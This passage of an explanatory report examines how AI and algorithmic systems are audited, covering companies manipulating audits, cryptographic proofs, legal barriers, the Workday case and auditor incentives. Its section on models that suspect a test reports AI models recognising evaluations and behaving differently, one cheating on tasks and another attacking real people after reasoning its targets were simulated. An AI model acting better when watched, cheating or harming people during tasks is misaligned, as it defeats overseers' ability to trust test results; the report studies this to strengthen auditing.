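Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider a more brazen company that gives the auditor false answers during the audit itself. The auditor can defend against this by knowing something about what honest answers would look like. That knowledge is useless if the company has it too, because the company can then choose answers that look both fair and plausible. A company can therefore easily fool a regulator that tests it on a public dataset.

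One proposed safeguard is for the auditor to privately collect cases with known correct answers. To look fair, the company has to change some of its model's answers, which usually turns some correct ones into mistakes. If the auditor finds more mistakes than an unmanipulated model would make, there is reason to suspect manipulation.

In tests on census records and photographs of celebrities, a company could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. More data solved the problem completely in only one of the four cases plotted, where the model judged whether people in photographs were smiling. Good models rarely get that wrong, so extra mistakes stand out. In the other three cases, the company could still hide some unfairness even when the auditor had 5,000 examples. The method is probably weakest where regulators need it most, as in hiring, because nobody can say for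 certain which rejected applicants would have been good employees.

It also fails if the correct answers are perfectly balanced between the groups. Making a biased model look fair then brings its answers closer to the correct ones, so the auditor sees no sign of the manipulation.

All these results assume that the company can tell which questions come from the auditor. An auditor can make its questions harder to identify by asking them one at a time through ordinary accounts, or it can collect the answers that real users received. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) reconstructed everything shown to two social media accounts they controlled during two election periods, then looked for the same posts through TikTok's and Meta's official research channels. Those channels left out some of the content, removed details and restricted what researchers could do. The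 restrictions were open rather than deceptive, but a researcher who used only the official channels would have had a distorted picture of what people saw. Undercover accounts work less well for auditing lenders, because lenders check who their applicants are.

### Models that suspect a test

Even if a company is honest, its model may behave differently for an auditor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

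A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it, and the evidence on how much this changes behaviour is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, the opportunity to cheat, and it did so in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of its behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and this comparison used a single situation, so peralice calls the results very tentative.

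Other researchers found smaller or opposite effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

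A model may also behave badly in a test because it thinks nothing is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI security test in July 2026. In reruns, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model believed the test was a simulation.

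Good behaviour deserves more suspicion, because if a model suspects a test almost every time, a clean result mainly shows how it behaves when it suspects one. In the worst case, a model would recognise 96% of tests and behave perfectly in all of those. Only 12 of 300 clean tests would then be evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Twelve clean tests can't rule out a failure rate of 22%, whereas 300 would have ruled out rates above about 1%. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but an auditor who sees only its good behaviour can't exclude the possibility, and running more tests of the same kind would help very little.

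*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's output too often included remarks that it was being tested. This refusal was probably more useful to readers than a favourable report would have been.

A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have recognised the test. The same paper examined the internal activity of six models and found that all of them distinguished test prompts from real ones to some degree. Anthropic used a similar approach on Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit. cheema objects that Anthropic published little or nothing about whether those choices became better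 or worse, or by how much. An auditor needs to know the direction and size of the change to judge how far to discount a result.

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, though each new model may be better at spotting them. An auditor with white-box access can also try to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved as it did with real users. Auditors would find it harder to tell whether this had worked on a model whose normal behaviour is unknown.

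Hsu and Arnesen's approach of comparing tests with real use seems the most promising, because it directly measures the gap between the two. But it needs records of users' activity, which outside auditors rarely get, and it can't be done before release. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would have to rely on evidence from earlier models, which may have behaved differently.

### What a cryptographic proof can settle

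Cryptography lets an auditor verify a company's claims about a model while the model stays secret. A zero-knowledge proof shows the auditor that a statement is true without revealing why. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes the kind researchers use for language models. The auditor can check the proof without repeating the computation, and learns nothing about the model's weights except that the statement is true.

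The lender would first publish a commitment to its model, which is a fingerprint that doesn't reveal the model but would no longer match if the lender changed it. It would commit to a dataset of applicants in the same way. It would then run the model on the data and produce a proof of a statement such as "the committed model approves both groups in this dataset at rates within the four-fifths limit". If the statement were false, the lender would have practically no chance of producing a proof that the auditor's software accepted.

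A proof of training shows that the lender produced the committed model by running a stated training procedure on a committed dataset. It could show, for example, that the lender trained the model on the data it declared and not on another set.

Neither proof shows that the lender uses the committed model on its customers. To show that, the lender would need to prove that each decision came from the committed model. This would solve the problem of mismatched versions and stop the lender from using one model for the auditor and another for its customers.

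How long a proof takes depends heavily on what the company has to prove. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM could prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. In 2025 FairZK proved a fairness bound for a model with 47 million parameters in about six minutes. Training takes much longer to prove. Kaizen, published by Abbaszadeh and colleagues in 2024, needed about 15 minutes for each training step of an image model with only 10 million parameters, so 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Newer systems are designed to make proofs of training practical, including *zkLLMPoT* for language models and *ZKBoost* (2026) for XGBoost, a smaller kind of model that is common in credit scoring. In 2025 Garcia Bourrée and colleagues described cryptographic audits as more intrusive and technically restrictive than black-box ones, and said they had yet to be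 adopted.

Even a free and instant proof would establish only the statement being proved, not that the applicants in the committed data resemble the real ones. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite research showing that a company that chooses its own data can make a biased system look fair. The lender could pick members of group B with unusually high incomes, and the proof would still be valid. It would be better for the auditor to supply the data and reveal it only after the lender had committed to its model.

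Auditors can't use cryptography to choose the criterion either. The lender in the table could prove that 70% of its flags were correct in both groups, even though it turned down group B's good applicants at more than twice the rate of group A's.

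## What legal barriers limit the evidence, and what is it worth in court?

Auditors who use undercover accounts or real users' feeds are harder to fool, but they may break the company's rules. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decisions, ran into this problem with Instagram. In March 2020 it began asking volunteers to install a browser add-on that recorded the posts Instagram showed them, and about 1,500 did. Early results suggested that photographs of women in underwear or bikinis were 54% more likely to reach the volunteers' feeds.

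In May 2021 Facebook, which owned Instagram, asked AlgorithmWatch to a meeting. Facebook said the project broke its terms of service, which banned automated data collection, and EU data protection law, because the add-on picked up posts by people who had never agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that its server deleted such data on arrival. It understood Facebook to be threatening legal action, but Facebook denied making a threat. In July 2021 AlgorithmWatch shut the project down and deleted what it had collected, because it couldn't risk a legal fight with a company that size. No court considered Facebook's claims.

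### What an outside auditor can be sued or prosecuted for

Terms of service are the most common obstacle. In 2022 a federal judge in California ruled that hiQ, a firm that scraped LinkedIn profiles, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by having contractors open fake accounts. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. Two years later the same judge held that Meta's terms did not bar the data company Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. An American auditor is therefore fairly safe scraping public pages, but most AI tools require an account. In the EU, the Court of Justice ruled in a 2015 Ryanair case that a website owner may restrict scraping by contract if neither copyright nor database rights protect the data. A 2019 directive cancels contract terms that stop research organisations from mining copyrighted works they can lawfully read, but a newspaper wouldn't usually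 qualify as a research organisation.

Anti-hacking law is less of a threat to auditors than it used to be. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), American researchers wanted to open fake accounts on job sites to test for discrimination, and the judge said that breaking a website's terms was not enough to make this a crime. The Supreme Court narrowed the federal anti-hacking statute in 2021, though it left open whether terms of service can ever define unlawful access. The EU's 2013 directive on cyberattacks takes a similar view of terms of service, but member states still punish people who get past a security measure. In 2024 a German court fined a programmer €3,000 for opening a database with a password he had found unprotected in a company's software, even though he had reported the flaw.

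American copyright law also forbids breaking digital locks on software, even if nothing is copied. Researchers asked for an exemption to test generative AI for bias and other harms, but the US Copyright Office refused in October 2024. It reasoned that their difficulties came mainly from companies' terms and account bans, and that much of what they did probably wasn't lock-breaking. That reasoning doesn't bind courts, and the next round of exemptions is due in 2027. EU law protects digital locks too. It lets a lawful user of a program study how the program behaves while running it, whatever the contract says, but lawmakers did not write that rule with remotely hosted AI models in mind.

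Trade secrecy mostly blocks access beyond a system's outputs. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected that he couldn't examine how COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, had rated him, because its developer kept the method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using the score, provided they received a written warning about its limits. American law allows an auditor to infer how a product behaves from lawfully obtained outputs, but using leaked files is risky. EU law gives individuals more access. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of how the check had used her data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a court or regulator, which decides what to disclose. Auditors have no such right to an explanation,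 but people who receive one could share it with them.

The last barrier is data protection law, which affects bias tests because the auditor has to know who belongs to which group. EU law tightly restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that these restrictions also cover data from which someone could infer such facts, in that case the name of a person's partner. An auditor who guesses ethnicity from surnames therefore probably needs explicit consent or a research exemption. The AI Act, as adopted, lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to correct bias, but it gives outsiders no similar permission.

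The restrictions can protect a company from its auditors. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the Digital Services Act bans platforms from using sensitive data to target advertisements, even where data protection law would have allowed it. To check whether a platform obeys the ban, an auditor may have to collect sensitive data about its users.

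The United States has no general federal law of this kind, but the data often don't exist. Lenders other than mortgage lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so an auditor of the invented lender would have to estimate race from names and addresses.

### A legal right to platform data

Outside researchers used to rely on whatever access platforms chose to offer. Twitter, now X, ended its free data service for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Article 40 of the Digital Services Act made access to data from the largest platforms and search engines a right. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains the two routes to access in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

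For data that anyone can see, such as public posts, researchers apply to the platform itself. For internal data, a national regulator has to vet them first. They must:

- belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the work
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential
- show that the request is necessary and proportionate
- study systemic risks in the EU, or what platforms do about them
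- publish the results free of charge

Researchers outside the EU can qualify, as *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* points out, but approval covers only one project. Hartmann and colleagues object that the vetted route excludes journalists and most campaign groups. ProPublica and The Markup, whose reporting helped bring about the Facebook housing settlement, would probably not qualify.

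The vetted route opened on 29 October 2025, when the delegated act setting out its detailed rules took effect. Tech Policy Press' *Time to deliver* adds up the deadlines and finds that the process can take up to 175 working days, close to nine months, if the platform asks for changes and then for mediation. A researcher who applied when an election was called could easily still be waiting for the data long after the vote.

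Most published complaints concern the older route to public data. Bekavac and Mayer describe opaque vetting, unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers, including through terms that barred them from scraping public posts. X appealed. The Commission can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, but Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the case law hasn't settled whether private parties, such as researchers, can enforce the Act in court.

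The vetted route may run into similar trouble, because neither the Act nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by offering only aggregated, anonymised datasets that they have defined in advance. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that platforms fear "fishing expeditions", a fair concern when a request has no clear purpose. But *Puppets or partners?* (2026) observes that researchers may not know enough about what a platform holds to specify what they need. It proposes a minimum list of data that every platform must provide, which seems sensible because researchers can't ask for specific data without knowing that it exists.

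Lack of funding also limits researchers' access to data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a vicious cycle in which researchers can't win grants without data and can't get through the application process for data without grants.

The right covers a little more AI than it did at first. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, and the duties start four months after a designation. But the AI Act has no counterpart to Article 40. Hartmann and colleagues found this surprising, because the Act tries to give AI developers better access to data. A university team that can apply to study TikTok's recommendations has no similar right to study a lender's scoring tool or a hiring product, even one the AI Act classes as high-risk.

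### Should the law protect good-faith testers?

One proposal is a safe harbour, a promise that researchers who follow certain rules won't be punished for testing. In 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to take legal action over good-faith research and not to close researchers' accounts for it. The second promise may matter more, because a company can close an account quickly and without going to court. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise, and the researchers most at risk are those studying companies that never made one.

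Brundage and colleagues want both developers and lawmakers to create safe harbours for auditors who follow established best practices. They say these should avoid "a liability gap". Such a gap could arise if a tester found a way into the invented lender's records, downloaded 50,000 loan applications and left them on an unprotected server, where thieves found them. If the safe harbour covered everything done in good faith, the applicants couldn't sue the tester. They might not be able to sue the lender either, if its security was reasonable.

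If passing an audit protected a developer from lawsuits, people harmed by its product would lose their claims because an auditor had missed something. The developer would also have good reason to hire an auditor who was likely to miss problems.

Neither problem is an argument against a narrow safe harbour. The law could stop companies from suing or prosecuting testers for breaking terms of service or getting round a filter, and leave everyone else's claims as they are. It is harder to decide who counts as acting in good faith. Protecting only accredited auditors would exclude people like AlgorithmWatch's volunteers, but if anyone could claim the protection afterwards, thieves would claim it too.

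### A disparity is not yet discrimination

In the invented four-fifths law, a ratio of 0.70 was enough to convict the lender. Real discrimination law usually requires more. Under the American theory of disparate impact, which covers neutral practices that harm one group more than others, a claimant must show that a particular practice caused the disparity. In an employment case, the employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have worked as well and done less harm. EU law on indirect discrimination similarly lets a company justify a practice by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim.

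The choice of comparison group can make a disparity disappear. The invented lender approved 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. Suppose it offers small loans, for which it approves 70% of applicants of either race, and large loans, for which it approves 20%:

| | White applicants | Approved | Black applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loans | 800 | 560 (70%) | 440 | 308 (70%) |
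| Large loans | 200 | 40 (20%) | 560 | 112 (20%) |
| All loans | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 1,000 | 420 (42%) |

The lender will say that it treats similar applicants alike. That may be a good answer if people freely chose which loan to ask for, but a bad one if the lender's website steered Black customers towards large loans. The approval figures can't show which happened. The US Supreme Court faced a similar question in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). Fewer than 2% of the district's teachers were Black, compared with 15.4% of teachers in the wider area if the city of St Louis was included and 5.7% if it wasn't. The court sent the case back for the lower court to decide which comparison was right.

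Deeper access is worth more in court because an auditor who can retrain the tool, not just query it, may be able to show that it would predict defaults just as well without postcodes. A version without postcodes would then be the less harmful alternative that the claimant needs.

Evidence from invented applicants can also count in court. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court let a Black tester sue a landlord for lying to her about vacancies, although she never meant to rent. The ruling rested on the wording of the housing statute, so employment law may not treat a tester who sends fake résumés the same way.

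### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched case on AI hiring shows how hard it can be to prove causation. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in February 2023. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some of the rejections came within hours. The judge, Rita Lin, threw out the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the disparate impact claims proceed. She also accepted that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). So a vendor may be held liable for its own product, although the law often fails to ensure this when many employers share a tool.

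As of early December 2026, no court has decided whether the software discriminates. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants, and on 10 November Workday asked the judge to deny that request and to break up the group bringing the age claim. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

*Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) sets out Workday's arguments, which are mostly about missing evidence. To belong to the age group, people must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. Each employer decides whether to switch the features on, and applicants can't see which employers have done so. The data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age.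 The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will have been rejected by both kinds of employer, even if the software made rejection much more likely at one kind. It would be more useful to compare rejection rates by age with and without the features, but the plaintiffs don't have the data.

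The age claim could also fail on the law. According to HR Dive, Workday argues that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact, as two appeals courts have held. Judge Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Private plaintiffs carry most of this burden because the federal regulator, the EEOC, has stepped back. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that in September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close all disparate impact investigations, following an executive order from President Trump. Even before that order, the EEOC had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

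### Audits that never reach the judge

Workday has tested its software for bias, but the plaintiffs suing it can't see the results. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, covered the testing data. As Maatman and colleagues explain, Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and Workday had not given the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that Workday mentions its bias testing in a public fact sheet, but Beeler found that Workday did not give up the privilege by mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit. Under this ruling, a company can tell customers that it tests for bias and keep the results from people who say the bias harmed them.

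She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, because the customers own them and Workday has no right to demand them for itself. An audit across employers would need these matched records. Some employers the plaintiffs approached had told them to ask Workday. The plaintiffs did win access to reports on the make-up of Workday's own workforce, since Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff.

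Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm that advises employers, recommend that companies put bias testing under their lawyers' direction to keep it privileged. The advice is understandable, because without some protection a company might decide it was safer never to test. But if every company follows it, courts will never see the most detailed audits. Beeler's reasoning suggests one way to avoid this. She gave weight to the fact that nobody had sent the data to a regulator, so an audit that the law requires and a regulator receives would be harder to call legal advice.

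Contracts can keep reports private too, as HireVue's non-disclosure agreements did, although a court can usually order disclosure despite a contract. Even legally required audits may be published with redactions. In their joint statement *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics ask that vetted researchers be able to read unredacted versions of the compulsory audits of large platforms.

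A favourable audit is not in itself a defence in court. It may cover a different version, period, employer or stage of the process from the one in dispute. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with 80% of white candidates, but the employer then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this overall result was no defence to claims by those who had failed the test. An audit that looked only at final promotions would have found no disparity against Black candidates.

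California treats audits as evidence that can help either side. Under rules in force since October 2025, a court may consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, what they found, and what the employer did about it. An employer that uses its test results as a defence will probably have to disclose them, so it can't easily claim privilege too. Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from answering a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of AI, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

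### Court-ordered disclosure in the EU

European claimants generally have weaker rights than Americans to demand an opponent's documents. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care, unless it proved otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year.

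The new Product Liability Directive remains in place. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. It counts software, including AI, as a product, so a person injured by a faulty AI system can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply, or if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. An audit report could be valuable both as evidence to request and as proof that the product broke such a rule.

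The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss. A patient harmed by a diagnostic tool could use the directive to get the tool's test records, but someone wrongly rejected by a hiring or credit tool could not.

That person has to rely on discrimination law, where the Court of Justice has offered some help. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected job applicant asked whom the employer had hired and why. The court held that she had no right to the information, but that a judge could treat the employer's refusal to disclose anything as part of the evidence of discrimination.

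## Who pays the auditor, and who checks the auditor's work?

A court or regulator that receives an audit report has to trust whoever wrote it. The hypothetical lender can choose its auditor, pay the fee and decide whether to hire the same firm next year. The auditor may lose the client by reporting that the scoring tool failed, but will probably suffer for passing a faulty tool only if somebody finds out.

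This arrangement can distort results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose the tool ought to fail, but the evidence is unclear enough that any one auditor has a 20% chance of passing it. If the lender sounds out five auditors before hiring one, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one of them leans towards a pass. The lender then hires that auditor.

Competition for clients adds to the problem, because auditors win business by having a reputation for leniency or by charging less for less work. Faveri and colleagues warn of a similar race to the bottom among the organisations that train and certify AI auditors. Two professional associations were already offering certificates in 2024, and the easiest way to sell more is to make the course shorter and cheaper.

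### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether a different arrangement helps comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire an outside auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator.

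The scheme already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate from the regulator every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed an inaccurate report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

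The researchers randomly assigned half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules. They chose an auditor for each of these plants at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

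Re-checking just a fifth of the readings can deter an auditor from falsifying many of them. If an auditor falsifies ten readings, and each has an independent 20% chance of being re-checked, there is an 89% chance that the engineers will re-measure at least one.

Towards the end of the second year, engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old rules. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it:

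| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported 93% of plants as meeting the dust limit, while the engineers found 59% of readings above it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

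About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The reduction was clear only for water pollution, and it seems to have come mostly from the dirtiest plants. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The regulator keeps its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it had little reason to clean up.

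Because the reforms came as a package, nobody can say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, so the pay change probably helped in its own right. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at plants still under the old rules after engineers had re-checked one of their clients.

### Would the same reforms work for AI?

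Some AI audit findings are as easy to re-check as a chimney's emissions, which a second engineer can sample again. If the lender's auditor hid a low impact ratio by pooling minority groups, a regulator with the same records could recalculate the ratio for each group. The recalculation would be more exact than a second pollution measurement, because last year's loan decisions don't change between visits.

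Many of the most important findings can't be checked against a simple measurement. An auditor might conclude that a developer's staff feel free to raise concerns, or that a model can't give useful help to someone building a weapon, and a competent auditor rechecking the work might disagree in good faith. Docking an auditor's pay for every such disagreement would encourage auditors to write whatever they expected the re-checker to write.

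Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body assign a second auditor, with the same access, to repeat some audits. They also suggest that researchers measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. These checks would expose carelessness and favouritism but miss any problem that both auditors overlooked.

Planted faults may suit AI audits better than re-checks do. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work in which an overseer secretly changes something and watches whether the person being supervised reports it. They thought re-checks were a good substitute in Gujarat. For an AI audit, a regulator could have specialists train a hidden flaw into a copy of a model and see whether the auditor finds it. That would test the auditor's technical skill and honesty, but would barely test their judgement of a company's management.

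Gujarat had two other advantages. It had plenty of auditors, with 42 firms working in the first year and more volunteering for the new scheme than it needed. It also had a regulator that punished polluters and had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants in the year before the study. The regulator had also approved the reforms and joined the study team, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the research. Accurate reports alone would probably not have reduced pollution, and an AI regulator without comparable powers shouldn't expect such reports to change what companies do.

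### Wirecard

An auditor can doubt a client's accounts and approve them anyway, as EY did with the payments company Wirecard, which it audited from 2009 to 2019. According to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*, EY wrote to the company twice in March 2017 that it lacked sufficient proof of revenue from 2015 and 2016, and threatened to qualify its opinion. On 5 April it approved the accounts without reservation. An accountant who later reviewed the documents could not understand how EY had done so and saw "serious failings", according to a court judgment reprinted by WPK (2026), the German chamber of public accountants.

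Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, after disclosing that €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist. An auditor that hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to accept a weak explanation from its client, whether or not it notices the temptation. The evidence here does not prove that EY, Wirecard's auditor, signed off on the accounts to keep its client. The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023) reports that the German regulator made no formal decision on whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently.

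The penalties were small. The regulator fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new public-interest clients, such as listed companies. Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures* notes that EY could still renew existing contracts. In Ireland, IAASA's *Public Notice Tony Kelly* (2023) records a €19,500 fine for a partner at another firm who had approved a Wirecard subsidiary's 2016 and 2017 accounts.

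Lawsuits could cost EY far more than the regulator's fine, but more than six years after Wirecard's collapse they have produced little compensation. Wirecard's insolvency administrator is seeking €1.5 billion, 3,000 times the fine. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has ordered EY to let him see its files, though he was too late to claim those for 2014 and 2015. In October 2026 the same court upheld a ruling that had dampened shareholders' hopes of compensation, as Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026) reports. The decision ended a test case meant to settle common questions for thousands of investors, and their lawyers now plan to resume the individual suits, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026).

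### The PIP breast implants

Wirecard's auditor didn't act on its doubts, whereas the rules for the French implant maker PIP required its auditor to check very little. PIP had appointed the German certification company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, an outside organisation that a member state designates to carry out conformity assessments. TÜV audited PIP's quality system. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone.

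Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. By then PIP was insolvent. She argued that TÜV would have discovered that PIP was using the wrong silicone if it had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, the notified body had to take all the steps needed to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but that national law determines when those people can sue.

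National courts disagreed about that. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* describes how a French court found TÜV liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while German courts had by then rejected every similar claim they had considered. Schmitt lost her case in Germany later in 2017. That year the EU replaced the directive with a regulation that requires unannounced visits at least once every five years.

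A duty to follow up on warning signs has little effect if the auditor never sees any. An AI auditor who reads only the documents a developer provides is in much the same position as TÜV was. Lawmakers who want auditors to test the live system or inspect the training records need to require it explicitly.

### What the usual remedies can do

Under rotation, a company must change auditors every few years. This keeps auditors from getting too close to a client and brings in someone with no past opinion to defend. But the new auditor still depends on companies for work, and Gujarat's three-year limit didn't stop auditors from inventing readings. A new auditor also needs time to learn a complicated system, which is a problem if the audit is annual and the system changes monthly.

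Cooling-off periods stop people from moving straight between an auditor and a company it audits. The same problem arises between auditors and their regulator. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because it had hired staff from the American audit regulator and used confidential information about which of its audits the regulator planned to inspect.

The voluntary AEF-1 standard for AI evaluators and the Digital Services Act's rules for audits of large platforms both prohibit fees that depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues think this isn't enough, because an auditor may still believe that future contracts or access depend on a favourable report. They list other possible sources of money: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or businesses that use AI for high-stakes work. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026 but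 didn't recommend one, since there is little evidence beyond experiments like Gujarat's.

Brundage and his co-authors are most hopeful about insurers and regulators. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has good reason to want an accurate audit. Duflo and colleagues cite research on credit ratings that supports changing who pays. The research compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. But insurers have little reason to look for harm that rarely leads to a successful claim, such as the wrongful rejection of a job applicant who never learns that an algorithm was involved. Two of Brundage's co-authors work for an AI insurance company, and several others work for organisations that assess AI developers, so some of them could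 gain from the arrangements the paper recommends.

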